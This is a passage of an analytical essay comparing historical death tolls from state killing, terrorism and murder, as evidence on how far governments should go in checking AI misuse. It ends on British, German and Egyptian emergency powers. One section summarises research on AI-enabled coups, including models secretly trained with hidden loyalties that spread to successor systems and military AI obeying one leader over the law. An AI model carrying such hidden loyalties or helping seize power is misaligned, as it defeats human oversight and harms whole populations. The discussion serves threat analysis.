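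Historians also disagree about whether the government killed the people who starved. It collected grain based on harvest figures that local officials had invented, and it exported millions of tonnes while peasants went hungry. Dikötter quotes Mao telling colleagues in 1959 that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Other historians who have read the same minutes think Mao meant cancelling half of the country's industrial projects. Rummel began counting the famine deaths as killings after a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday persuaded him that Mao had known people were starving.

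Historians disagree in a similar way about the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933. Snyder counts the starvation in Ukraine as deliberate, because Stalin's government kept seizing food and stopped peasants from leaving. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft blame reckless policies and find no plan to starve people.

Intent matters less for the first premise than for a charge of murder. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. If he is right, the deaths in the Great Leap Forward belong among the harms of unchecked power even if nobody intended them. Comparing them with deaths from terrorism as if both were murders would still be misleading. Colonial deaths also complicate the premise, because several colonial powers had elections and a free press at home, though their subjects overseas could rarely use either to restrain them.

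### Tabarrok's list

Tabarrok supports his argument against a panopticon with a list of the worst events in history. He writes that states were responsible for the only man-made events to come close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation, the death of 15 per cent of humanity.

His most cautious claim is that the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, which would be about 40 million people. Such figures are based largely on Chinese household registers, which shrank by tens of millions of people during the thirteenth century. Nobody knows how many of the missing people had died and how many had fled or gone unregistered. He also writes that the Thirty Years' War killed nearly half of the population of the Holy Roman Empire. Modern estimates are about 15 to 35 per cent, and disease and hunger caused most of those deaths.

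He says the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of their own people, but about that share died from all causes, including starvation, overwork and disease. He also says China and the Soviet Union probably killed more than 100 million people between them. This fits Rummel's figures, but Valentino's highest estimates for the two countries add up to 66 million.

The list also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, in which at least 20 million people died, again mostly from hunger and disease. A religious movement started the rebellion and soon built its own army and state. Tabarrok therefore exaggerates, but his general point holds, because no terrorist or criminal group has killed people on this scale without first becoming something like a government.

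### Civilians killed since 1989

Better data exist for recent decades. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a research group in Sweden, has counted *one-sided violence* since 1989. *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson, 2026) defines this as a government or formally organised group using armed force against civilians and causing at least 25 deaths in a year. Civilians who die in crossfire or bombardment generally count as battle deaths instead. When sources conflict and none is clearly more reliable, Uppsala's researchers usually take the lower figure.

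They also leave out killings in custody, such as those of protesters killed in prison rather than shot in the street. *Trends in One-sided Violence by Non-state Actors* (Eck and Hultman, 2016) points out that journalists under repressive governments report fewer atrocities because they fear punishment. The figures for governments are therefore probably too low, and they don't cover repression by detention, such as China's camps in Xinjiang.

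Our World in Data's *Millions have died in conflicts since the Cold War* (2024) puts deaths from one-sided violence between 1989 and 2025 at about 1.3 million. That averages 35,000 a year, but few years were close to the average. Rwanda accounts for about 800,000 conflict deaths of all kinds, most of them in the 1994 genocide, which its government organised. Outside Rwanda, one-sided violence killed roughly 14,000 people a year.

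The worst year since then was 2025. Uppsala University's summary of the latest data, *UCDP* (2026), gives about 76,500 deaths, more than five times as many as in 2024. The main reason was the massacre in El Fasher, in Sudan's Darfur region, after the Rapid Support Forces captured the city from the army. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, attributes almost 5,900 of the year's deaths to governments, which leaves about 70,600 for armed groups. Uppsala's Therese Pettersson told Arizona Public Radio (2026) that the governments included those of Syria and Tanzania. The violence in Tanzania followed an election.

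The figure for Sudan is disputed. ACLED, another organisation that monitors conflicts, counted only about 19,000 deaths from political violence there in 2025. *Sudan's Death Toll in 2025 Could Be As High As 100,000* (allAfrica, 2026) explains that ACLED leaves out deaths it cannot link to a specific incident and takes the most conservative figure when sources disagree. Uppsala also accepts totals that cover a longer period or a wider area. Its figure of 60,000 for El Fasher comes from a Yale University laboratory that used satellite images and survivors' reports, and its high estimate is 75,000. The United Nations reported 11,300 civilian deaths for the whole country, according to the UK Home Office. Estimates for last year differ this much even with satellite images, so precise figures for the 1930s deserve little trust.

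### Terrorism and murder

The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database covers attacks since 1970 in which non-state actors use illegal violence for political, religious or similar ends. It therefore excludes attacks by governments. Yearly deaths, including those of attackers, ranged from about 7,800 in 2010 to about 44,500 in 2014.

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) uses a different database, TerrorismTracker, which starts in 2007. The index reports 5,582 deaths in 2025, the fewest in the series, and a peak of 10,882 in 2015. When the same institute relied on the Maryland data, it reported about 29,000 deaths for 2015, so the choice of database changes that year's figure almost threefold.

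Only 1 per cent of deaths from terrorism in 2025 occurred outside countries in conflict, and Western countries had 57 deaths. Many of the victims also appear in Uppsala's data. Our World in Data's *Counting world conflict deaths* notes that Uppsala requires some degree of organisation, so its data exclude the victims of lone attackers.

Murder kills far more people. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates about 458,000 intentional homicides in 2021, and between 400,000 and 450,000 in most of the preceding twenty years. The UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions* gives a rate of 5.1 per 100,000 people for 2024, or about 415,000 deaths. UNODC's *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021* attributes only about 22 per cent of homicides to gangs and organised crime, or roughly 100,000 deaths that year. Even that is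 more than the number of deaths from either terrorism or the one-sided violence of 2025.

The rows of the table overlap, so they cannot be added together. For example, terrorist killings also count as homicides, as Our World in Data's *Homicides* explains.

| Category | Period | Deaths per year | Range and main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democide, Rummel's 1994 total | 1900–1987 | 1.9 million | Up to 4.1 million on his highest figure |
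| Democide, revised total in *20th Century Democide* | 1900–1999 | 2.6 million | 1.7 million without the two late additions |
| Stalin's Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Mao's China and the Khmer Rouge: Snyder, Valentino and Heuveline | Spread over 1900–1999 | 280,000–810,000 | Depends mainly on which famine deaths count |
| One-sided violence by anyone, Our World in Data | 1989–2025 | 35,000 on average | About 14,000 outside Rwanda; 76,500 in 2025 |
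| One-sided violence by governments, Rustad | 2025 | 5,900 | Hundreds of thousands in 1994; leaves out deaths in custody |
| One-sided violence by armed groups, Eck and Hultman | 1989–2014 | 6,600 on average | Under 2,000 in 2011; 35,273 in 1996 |
| One-sided violence by armed groups, from Rustad's figures | 2025 | 70,600 | About 60,000 rest on one disputed estimate |
| Terrorism, Institute for Economics & Peace | 2007–2025 | 5,582–10,882 | Lowest and highest years |
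| Terrorism, Global Terrorism Database | 2010–2014 | 7,800–44,500 | Includes attackers |
| Homicide, UNODC | About 2000–2021 | 400,000–458,000 | About 415,000 in 2024 |
| Homicide by gangs and organised crime, UNODC | 2021 | About 100,000 | Varies sharply with gang wars |

Nobody has worldwide homicide figures for most of the twentieth century. At a constant rate of about 6 per 100,000 a year and an average world population of about three billion, murderers would have killed about 18 million people. The four regimes in the table killed at least 28 million on the lower estimates, and other governments killed people too. The premise therefore holds for the century. But in a typical year since 1989, murderers have killed many times more people than governments have through one-sided violence.

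### A few regimes and a few years

State killing is extremely concentrated. Rummel attributed 128 million of his original 169 million deaths, about three quarters, to four regimes: the Soviet Union, Communist China, Nazi Germany and Nationalist China. Most governments kill no civilians in most years, at least by Uppsala's definition. Only fourteen did in 2024, according to Rustad's 2025 edition of *Conflict Trends*. An average of 1.9 million deaths a year therefore doesn't describe the typical government or the worst one, and it is a poor guide to what a state will do in an ordinary decade. It does reflect how much a single disastrous regime can add to the total.

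The shares of civilian killings committed by governments and by armed groups also change quickly. In 2022 the Ethiopian, Eritrean and Russian governments committed most of the one-sided violence in the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine, according to *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states*. *Organized violence 1989-2024, and the challenges of identifying civilian victims* attributes the increase in one-sided violence in 2024 to attacks by Islamic State in Africa and killings by armed groups in Haiti. Islamic State killed 4,186 civilians in Iraq and Syria in 2014, about 70 per cent of the number that all the world's governments together killed in 2025.

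Eck and Hultman's average implies that armed groups killed about 170,000 civilians between 1989 and 2014. Adding the 70,600 from 2025 gives at least 240,000, out of roughly half a million deaths outside Rwanda. This total leaves out everyone armed groups killed from 2015 to 2024, so they have probably done more than half of the killing outside Rwanda.

But many of the deadliest armed groups had governments behind them. The most civilians that any non-state group killed in one year up to 2014 was 30,110, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1996. Rwanda supported the group, a rebel alliance, with weapons and soldiers, and within a year the alliance was the government. Next are the Bosnian Serb forces, which Serbia supported and which killed 8,360 people in 1995, the year of the Srebrenica massacre. The Rapid Support Forces grew out of militias that Sudan's government had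 armed to fight in Darfur, but Uppsala counts them as a non-state group because they don't control the capital. Simply comparing killings by states and non-state groups leaves out this government support, as well as the effect of state abuses on recruitment. In sub-Saharan Africa, 71 per cent of recruits to violent extremist groups named abuses by state security forces as the tipping point, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace.

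### The deadliest attacks

Terrorists who hold no territory have killed far fewer people at a time. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000, more than any other terrorist attack. The deadliest attack of 2023, the Hamas assault on Israel, killed over 1,100, and the deadliest attacks of 2024 and 2025 killed 237 and 120. Armed forces that controlled the ground and had weeks to kill committed the massacres with tens of thousands of victims, such as the one in El Fasher.

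Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that expected an apocalyptic war, came closest to showing what a private group could do with weapons of mass destruction. It had thousands of followers, trained scientists and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Members sprayed what they hoped was botulinum toxin from trucks, with no known casualties. In 1993 they released anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo, but it was a harmless vaccine strain. They then built a factory to produce about 70 tonnes of the nerve agent sarin, but it never worked properly.

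The group did make smaller amounts of sarin. In June 1994 it released some from a truck in Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 five members boarded trains on the Tokyo subway and pierced plastic bags of impure sarin with sharpened umbrellas. The attack killed 14 people, including some who died years later, and injured thousands. The Iraqi government, by comparison, killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988.

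Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and colleagues interviewed several of the group's imprisoned members for a 2011 study. They found that the group lacked practical experience, gave important work to members who were loyal but not always competent, and had much more trouble making biological weapons than chemical ones. Money had not been the main obstacle. Danzig and his colleagues took little reassurance from the group's difficulties and compared such attempts to Russian roulette.

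Police found traces of sarin by-products near Aum's compound in late 1994, but they were slow to move against a registered religion. They planned a raid for 22 March 1995. Aum's leaders heard about the raid, had a batch of sarin made in a hurry, and attacked the subway on 20 March.

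## What past death counts can show about AI

A government considering a new power over AI has to judge how much the power would raise the risk of tyranny and how much it would lower the risk of an attack. Past death totals, such as those from Stalin's rule and Aum Shinrikyo's attacks, do not measure either change. They provide some evidence about both, but less than people who quote them tend to assume.

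### One more power in a democracy

Regimes that had already destroyed the courts, the opposition parties and the free press did most of the killing behind the first premise. Of the 169 million democide deaths in Rummel's original count, he attributed about 138 million to totalitarian governments, 29 million to authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies. Most of the democracies' victims were foreigners, such as civilians in bombed cities. Even if democracies were responsible for all 50 million of the colonial deaths he added later, totalitarian governments would still have killed far more people.

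A country with working courts that sets up a licensing office is still far from the regimes at the top of that scale. Someone who fears new powers can reply that deaths rise so steeply along the scale that even a small move towards totalitarian rule is dangerous.

This reply is correct in principle, so it matters how often democracies have gone that far. Counting each country's years separately, democracies have governed for roughly 6,000 years since 1900. Only one democracy, Germany's Weimar Republic, turned into a regime that killed more than 10 million people. In the next-deadliest case, Japan, elected governments gave way to military rule in the 1930s, and Rummel attributed about six million deaths to the country. The base rate for a German-sized disaster is therefore about one in 6,000 per democracy per year. Because this estimate rests on a single case, the true rate could be five times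 higher or forty times lower.

The other regimes with the highest death tolls took power through revolution or civil war. The Bolsheviks, the Chinese Communists and the Khmer Rouge then built their own security police, and didn't need surveillance laws passed earlier by a well-meaning parliament. Most of the deaths in the totals are therefore weak evidence about the danger that the argument describes, in which a democracy gradually creates powers that a future tyrant could use. The record of how democracies have used their own emergency powers is much better evidence.

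### The killing that states prevent

Nobody records the murders that police and courts prevent, so a count of state killing leaves out one of the main benefits of states. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no common power over them live in constant fear of violent death. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker tries to supply evidence for this. He reports that war caused an average of 15 per cent of deaths at 21 archaeological sites left by societies without states. He puts the share for the twentieth century at about 3 per cent, even when genocides, purges and man-made famines are included. He also cites historians' estimates that England's murder rate fell from over 20 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century.

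At 25 murders per 100,000 people, a world of 8.2 billion would have about two million murders a year, compared with about 415,000 in 2024. If states were responsible for the whole difference, they would be preventing about 1.6 million murders a year, close to the 1.9 million killings a year in Rummel's original total.

States don't deserve all the credit for the decline in violent deaths. Surgeons now save many people who would have died of a stab wound in 1350, and medieval England already had a king and courts. The prehistoric evidence is weaker still. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected in 2013 that the sites on Pinker's list were unusually violent and cannot represent prehistory as a whole. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) studied two thousand years of wars and found no statistical support for the claim that large wars have become less likely.

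Even if Pinker is right, his evidence compares having a state with not having one. No government considering identity checks for AI customers faces that choice. The Hobbesian argument therefore shares a weakness with the comparison it answers, since both use a total to judge a small change. Most of Western Europe has a murder rate of about 1 per 100,000 or less under governments that voters and judges can restrain, so a state can keep ordinary murder rare without unchecked power. Murder rates don't show whether such a state could also stop a few people with a weapon of mass destruction.

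### Why averages predict poorly

Like state killings, deaths from terrorism are concentrated in a few events, so past averages are a poor guide to future deaths. Before September 2001, the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States was the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 18 times as many.

Such jumps follow a rough pattern. Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch found in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) that attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. Suppose an attack on the scale of 11 September happens once in fifty years. If the pattern held however large attacks became, an attack that killed 10 million people would happen about once in four million years.

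That figure is too precise to believe, because it extends the pattern to attacks more than 3,000 times as deadly as any in the data. Even so, the risk of a ten-million-death attack is negligible if terrorists keep the tools they have had since the 1960s. The case for strong measures therefore depends on new technology having raised that risk. Anyone who puts it at one in a thousand a year must believe that new technology has made such an attack thousands of times more likely. This may be true, but the death counts contain no evidence for it.

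For states, the past average may even be too low. Cirillo and Taleb argue that when a few enormous events account for most war deaths, the average so far probably understates the danger, because the worst possible events have yet to happen. The same reasoning applies to state killing. Fifty years without a regime like Mao's may mean the world has become safer, or it may just be luck.

### Rulers who need fewer people

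AI could also make states' past record a poor guide to the future. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but commandos from the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Amodei worries that capable AI would free rulers from depending on people who can refuse such orders.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power today need soldiers to fight for them, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these groups can stop cooperating. If AI systems could do enough of their work, a handful of people could take over a country without persuading these groups to help. Davidson and his colleagues think this could happen even in an established democracy.

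A head of government could commission military AI systems that obey him personally and ignore the law. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to him, and if that model helped to build its successors, the loyalty could spread to systems that the army later bought. A small group could also keep sole use of a model that was much better than any other at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Rules against misuse that reserve the strongest models for a few approved users could create this kind of exclusive access. Davidson and his colleagues recommend that several institutions share access to such models, that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, and that outside experts check the models for hidden loyalties.

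Routine repression would need fewer people too. The Stasi employed about 91,000 people full time in 1989 to watch a country of 16 million. AI systems can already transcribe phone calls, translate them and calculate a threat score, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from CSIS, a Washington research institute.

One reason to doubt that AI enforcers would make rulers much more murderous is that human enforcers have seldom refused to kill. The historian Christopher Browning describes how, in July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse men who did not feel able to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once, though more dropped out during the day. Refusal has done more to stop coups than massacres, so AI enforcers would probably matter most by making it easier for rulers to take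 and keep power. That could also raise the death toll, because a regime that nobody can remove could kill more people over time.

This is a forecast. No army can yet operate without soldiers, and AI systems might refuse some orders unless their owners train them not to. But if the forecast is right, even a perfect record of twentieth-century deaths would understate what an unchecked government could do in the twenty-first century.

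### AI misuse in late 2026

Criminals already use AI to break into computers. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in such attacks since September 2026. The attackers combine software that security teams wrote to test their own defences with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The combination works faster than a human attacker, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run.

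But according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency also judged that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker would have lacked without them, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC predicts that AI will increase the speed and scale of attacks but is unlikely to fundamentally change attackers' goals.

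Such findings can go out of date quickly. Only three weeks before the report of a marked rise, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The best models are well ahead of the tools that criminals are using. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than its earlier tests and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public versions would not perform the same way. Safeguards would not stop criminals if an open-weight model reached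 the same level.

Cyberattacks do a lot of damage, but they have killed very few people. A London hospital trust concluded that a long wait for a blood test during a 2024 ransomware attack contributed to one patient's death. A comparison based on deaths therefore gives almost no weight to cyberattacks, the one form of AI misuse that has clearly increased.

Fears of mass killing center on biology, where the evidence is harder to interpret. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of practical tasks. About half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with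 five of the 76 without it.

The people with AI did get further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which terrorists would have to obtain themselves without attracting attention.

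A later analysis makes the result less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, 60 people with AI requested materials, but only 29 of them then used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. Poor manual skill contributed to the failures, but so did bad advice from the models, and the models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Nobody can tell how many more participants would have succeeded with better advice.

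AI already helps much more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets that allowed a comparison. But answering questions correctly is only part of making a weapon, and none of these studies recruited people who wanted to kill anyone.

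### Why terrorists may keep to simple weapons

Many terrorism researchers expect AI to make familiar attacks somewhat easier but doubt that it will lead to catastrophic ones. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue in the CSIS brief that terrorist groups are conservative about weapons because a failed experiment wastes scarce money and may expose the group to the police. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and they still work. Most groups also have supporters whom they don't want to kill, which makes a contagious disease a poor weapon.

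Their most concrete example of AI assistance fits this view. Indian investigators reportedly say that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube as well as ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive rocket, which is an old type of weapon.

Brian Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, expects AI to change terrorism but not to increase its scale. *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) predicts that small groups will use open-weight models to guide drones that choose their own targets, probably within a few years. Terrorists who attack civilians can accept much cruder targeting than armies, which hesitate to use weapons that can't tell soldiers from civilians. Fishman acknowledges that he has a commercial interest in concern about misuse, since he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers. Nevertheless,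 he recommends clearer criminal laws and better protection for likely targets, which give little support to mass surveillance.

This view is persuasive about groups with political aims, but Byman and Subrahmanian say the greater danger comes from cults and individuals who want mass death for its own sake and have no supporters to lose. Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual." We can learn little about them from the habits of a thousand ordinary terrorist groups, and one success by such a person could do more harm than all of those groups combined.

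### A break-even calculation

A simple formula shows when the lives that a measure saves from attacks equal the lives it costs by making tyranny more likely. If the measure lowers by *p* the yearly chance of an attack that kills *A* people, and raises by *q* the yearly chance that a regime comes to power and kills *R* people, it breaks even when

*q* = *p* × *A* ÷ *R*

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A measure that cuts the yearly chance of an attack killing 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points saves 10,000 expected lives a year. If an authoritarian regime would kill 20 million, the measure saves lives on balance only if it raises the yearly chance of that regime by less than 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000.

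The table changes the starting case in one respect at a time, except in the last row, which represents attacks with simple weapons.

| Illustrative case | Expected lives saved per year | Break-even rise in the yearly chance of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10,000 | 0.05 points |
| The attack would kill 1 million | 1,000 | 0.005 points |
| The attack would kill 100 million | 100,000 | 0.5 points |
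| The measure cuts the chance of attack by only 0.01 points | 1,000 | 0.005 points |
| The regime would kill 2 million | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| The regime would kill 60 million | 10,000 | 0.017 points |
| The measure cuts the chance of an attack killing 1,000 by 10 points | 100 | 0.0005 points |

If terrorists use only simple weapons, as in the last row, raising the chance of the regime by one in 200,000 is enough to cancel the measure's benefit. If they can kill 100 million people, the measure is worthwhile even if it raises that chance by almost one in 200. People who agree about the danger of tyranny can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the measure because they disagree about which weapons terrorists could use.

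The break-even rise also depends on how long each effect lasts. Suppose the measure prevents attacks for ten years, until better defences make it unnecessary, but the power stays in place for fifty and adds the same risk each year. The measure then saves 100,000 lives in total, and the break-even rise falls from 0.05 to 0.01 points a year. A successful attack might also bring the regime to power. If each successful attack had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, preventing attacks would save another 2,000 expected lives a year, and the break-even rise in the starting case would go up to 0.06 points a year.

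The number of people the regime would kill is the least uncertain input, because several such regimes have existed and historians' estimates of the deaths under each differ by a factor of about two to five. The size of the worst attack is much less certain, since no terrorist attack has killed anywhere near a million people.

Estimating how far a measure would lower the chance of an attack is harder still. Laboratory trials can test whether AI helps a beginner, but they don't measure how many people would use that help to kill, or how many of those people the measure would stop. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) focuses on the gap between what tests of AI models measure and an estimate of real-world risk. A measure also can't remove more risk than exists. If the past pattern of terrorist attacks still held, eliminating ten-million-death attacks would save about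 two lives a year in expectation.

The effect on the chance of tyranny is the hardest input to estimate. If the measure affects only one democracy, the break-even rise of 0.05 percentage points is three times the historical base rate of about one in 6,000. That seems too large an effect for a customer check. But if 90 democracies adopted the measure and it still prevented only 10,000 deaths a year in total, the break-even rise for each country would be one in 180,000, or about 3 per cent of the base rate. Historians could not detect an effect that small, so governments could not rule it out.

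The formula is therefore more useful for comparing measures than for judging any one of them. Stockpiling vaccines barely raises the chance of tyranny, so it can be worthwhile even if it only slightly reduces deaths from an attack. Surveillance of everyone would have to prevent a great many deaths to be justified, and its supporters would have to show that the attacks it is meant to stop are likely enough for it to prevent that many.

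## Emergency powers that outlasted the emergency

The longer a new power lasts, the more chances governments have to abuse it. The best-known account of why such powers last is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), by the economic historian Robert Higgs. According to Econlib's summary, Higgs argued that the US federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. During each crisis it raised taxes, spent more and regulated more, and it kept some of the added power afterwards. Higgs called this the ratchet effect.

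Whether the Second World War permanently expanded the US government depends on what one measures. Federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of GDP in 1940 to over 40 per cent in 1944, then fell to about 11 per cent by 1948, so the ratchet effect on spending was small. But employers still deduct income tax from wages under a system that Congress introduced in 1943 to pay for the war. Higgs cares more about changes like this one. According to *Delineating the Dead Hand of the Past*, a review of the book, he thinks the essence of government is "coercive power", which its size rarely reflects.

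This makes his theory harder to test, since coercive power has no unit of measurement. A crisis also has a ratchet effect only if the state ends up with more power than it would have had without the crisis, and nobody can directly observe how much it would have had. Government grew in almost every rich country during the twentieth century, including Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars.

### Why officials keep powers

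Mercatus Center's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* divides the ratchet into phases and attributes each one to opportunists inside and outside government. An agency that gains staff and a budget in a crisis has reason to argue that the danger continues, and so do its suppliers.

Emergency powers also set precedents. Officials who need a law in a hurry look for an old one, so even a lapsed power makes the next one easier to pass. People get used to restrictions, too. Someone who has shown identity papers at every airport since childhood is unlikely to see the check as an emergency measure.

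In a democracy, fear of blame may be the strongest reason emergency powers persist. If a minister gives up a power and terrorists then attack, opponents will blame the minister, even if the power would not have stopped the attack. Keeping an unneeded power harms a few suspects whom most voters never meet, so a minister who privately thinks the power useless may still renew it.

A simpler possible explanation than any of these is that the danger still exists. A government that keeps its wartime powers during a war is not an example of a ratchet effect, so in each of the following cases it matters whether the threat had faded by the time the power was due to end.

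### Germany, 1933

On the night of 27 February 1933, somebody set fire to the Reichstag, the German parliament building. Police arrested Marinus van der Lubbe, a young Dutch communist, at the scene. The fire killed nobody. Adolf Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks, and an election was six days away.

The next morning, the cabinet heard a report on the fire from Hermann Göring, one of its Nazi ministers, and decided on what AP's *Martial Law Is Invoked After Reichstag Fire* (1933) called "virtual martial law under police regime". President Paul von Hindenburg signed the decree that day. It suspended seven articles of the constitution, including those that protected personal liberty, free speech, private letters and the home. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, police could now jail political opponents without a specific charge, and the central government could overthrow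 state and local governments.

The decree suspended the seven articles "until further notice", according to the translation in German History in Documents and Images' *Decree of the Reich President for the Protection of the People*. Its only real limit was its stated purpose of defence against communist violence. The police arrested thousands of Communists and Social Democrats before the election, and the courts soon applied the decree well beyond that purpose. In *The Dual State* (1941), the lawyer Ernst Fraenkel described rulings that let the police use it against church groups, on the grounds that religious disputes divided Germans and so helped communism. The decree stayed in force until the regime fell in 1945.

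### Britain, 1974

On 21 November 1974, IRA bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people and injured more than 180. Some factory workers in the city refused to work alongside Irish colleagues, and somebody threw a petrol bomb into a Catholic church. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in three days, according to Prospect's *The Way We Were*. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary who introduced the bill, told Parliament that "the powers are Draconian". Police could hold terrorist suspects for 48 hours without charge, and for another five days if a minister agreed. The home secretary could also bar people from Great Britain, which often meant sending them back to Northern Ireland.

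The speed was partly due to ministers using a similar Act of 1939 as a model for the 1974 Act. Parliament had passed the 1939 Act against an earlier IRA bombing campaign. It was "allowed to expire in 1953", according to WordDisk's *Prevention of Terrorism Act (Northern Ireland)*, more than a decade after that campaign had ended.

The 1974 Act was due to expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament renewed it, then replaced it with new temporary Acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The 1984 Act could last no more than five years, but Parliament could keep renewing the 1989 Act by a yearly vote, with no final date. This probably explains why Quill Project's *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Bill* dates the change to a permanent law to 1988, when the bill for the 1989 Act came before Parliament. But Parliament was still renewing the Act's "temporary provisions" in 2000.

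For most of this period the IRA was still killing people, so renewal is weak evidence of a ratchet. Events after the main threat faded are better evidence. The IRA declared a ceasefire in 1994, and a Conservative government asked a judge, Lord Lloyd, what counter-terrorism law Britain would need if peace lasted. He recommended a permanent law, mainly because of international terrorism. The Labour Party had voted for years against the temporary Act, partly because of how police used it. Once in government, Labour passed the Terrorism Act 2000, which Statewatch's *UK* describes as permanent and "also broader in its scope and application" than the emergency laws. The new definition of terrorism covered any political, religious or ideological cause, and included serious damage to property.

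In 1974 Jenkins justified the powers by one specific danger, and when it faded, Parliament found another justification for most of them. Parliament may have correctly foreseen a new danger. Lloyd's supporters can point out that al-Qaeda attacked the United States in 2001 and that four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London in 2005.

The temporary Acts mainly affected Irish people living in Britain. The sociologist Paddy Hillyard found that police held about 7,000 people under the Acts between 1974 and 1991 in connection with Northern Ireland, and released 86 per cent without charge. Members of the Guildford Four were among the first people held, and they confessed under interrogation to bombings they had not committed. They spent about 15 years in prison before the Court of Appeal quashed their convictions.

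### Egypt, 1981

Islamist soldiers killed President Anwar Sadat and about ten other people at a military parade in Cairo on 6 October 1981. The government declared a state of emergency the same day. Egyptians had already lived under one from 1967 until 1980.

Egypt's emergency law, which dates from 1958, let the authorities detain people without charge, ban gatherings, censor newspapers and try suspects in special courts that allowed no ordinary appeal. The state of emergency declared in 1981 was supposed to last a year. Parliament, which President Hosni Mubarak's party dominated, extended it repeatedly, usually for two or three years at a time. When Mubarak ran for re-election in 2005, he promised to replace the emergency law with a counter-terrorism law. He had not done so when a mass uprising forced him out in February 2011. Ending the emergency was one of the protesters' demands. The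 generals who replaced him kept it in place until it expired on 31 May 2012, after almost 31 years.

Egypt faced serious terrorism during part of its state of emergency. In the 1990s, fighting between Islamist insurgents and the security forces killed more than a thousand people. But the emergency also covered years with little violence, such as the mid-1980s and 1998 to 2003. In the 2000s, human rights groups estimated that the government was holding between about 5,000 and well over 10,000 people without charge.

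The state of emergency also protected Mubarak from political rivals. It allowed him to send civilians to military courts, which jailed more than 50 members of the Muslim Brotherhood, his strongest opposition, shortly before the 1995 parliamentary election. Several of them had planned to run in it. Of the four cases after 1945, this is the clearest example of an emergency power that made a ruler harder to remove.

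To prevent a repeat, Egypt's 2014 constitution limited a state of emergency to three months, with one three-month extension. After bombers killed at least 45 people at two churches in April 2017, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared a new emergency. The constitution didn't limit the number of emergencies, so he declared another one shortly after each six-month period ran out, and continued until October 2021.

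### France, 2015

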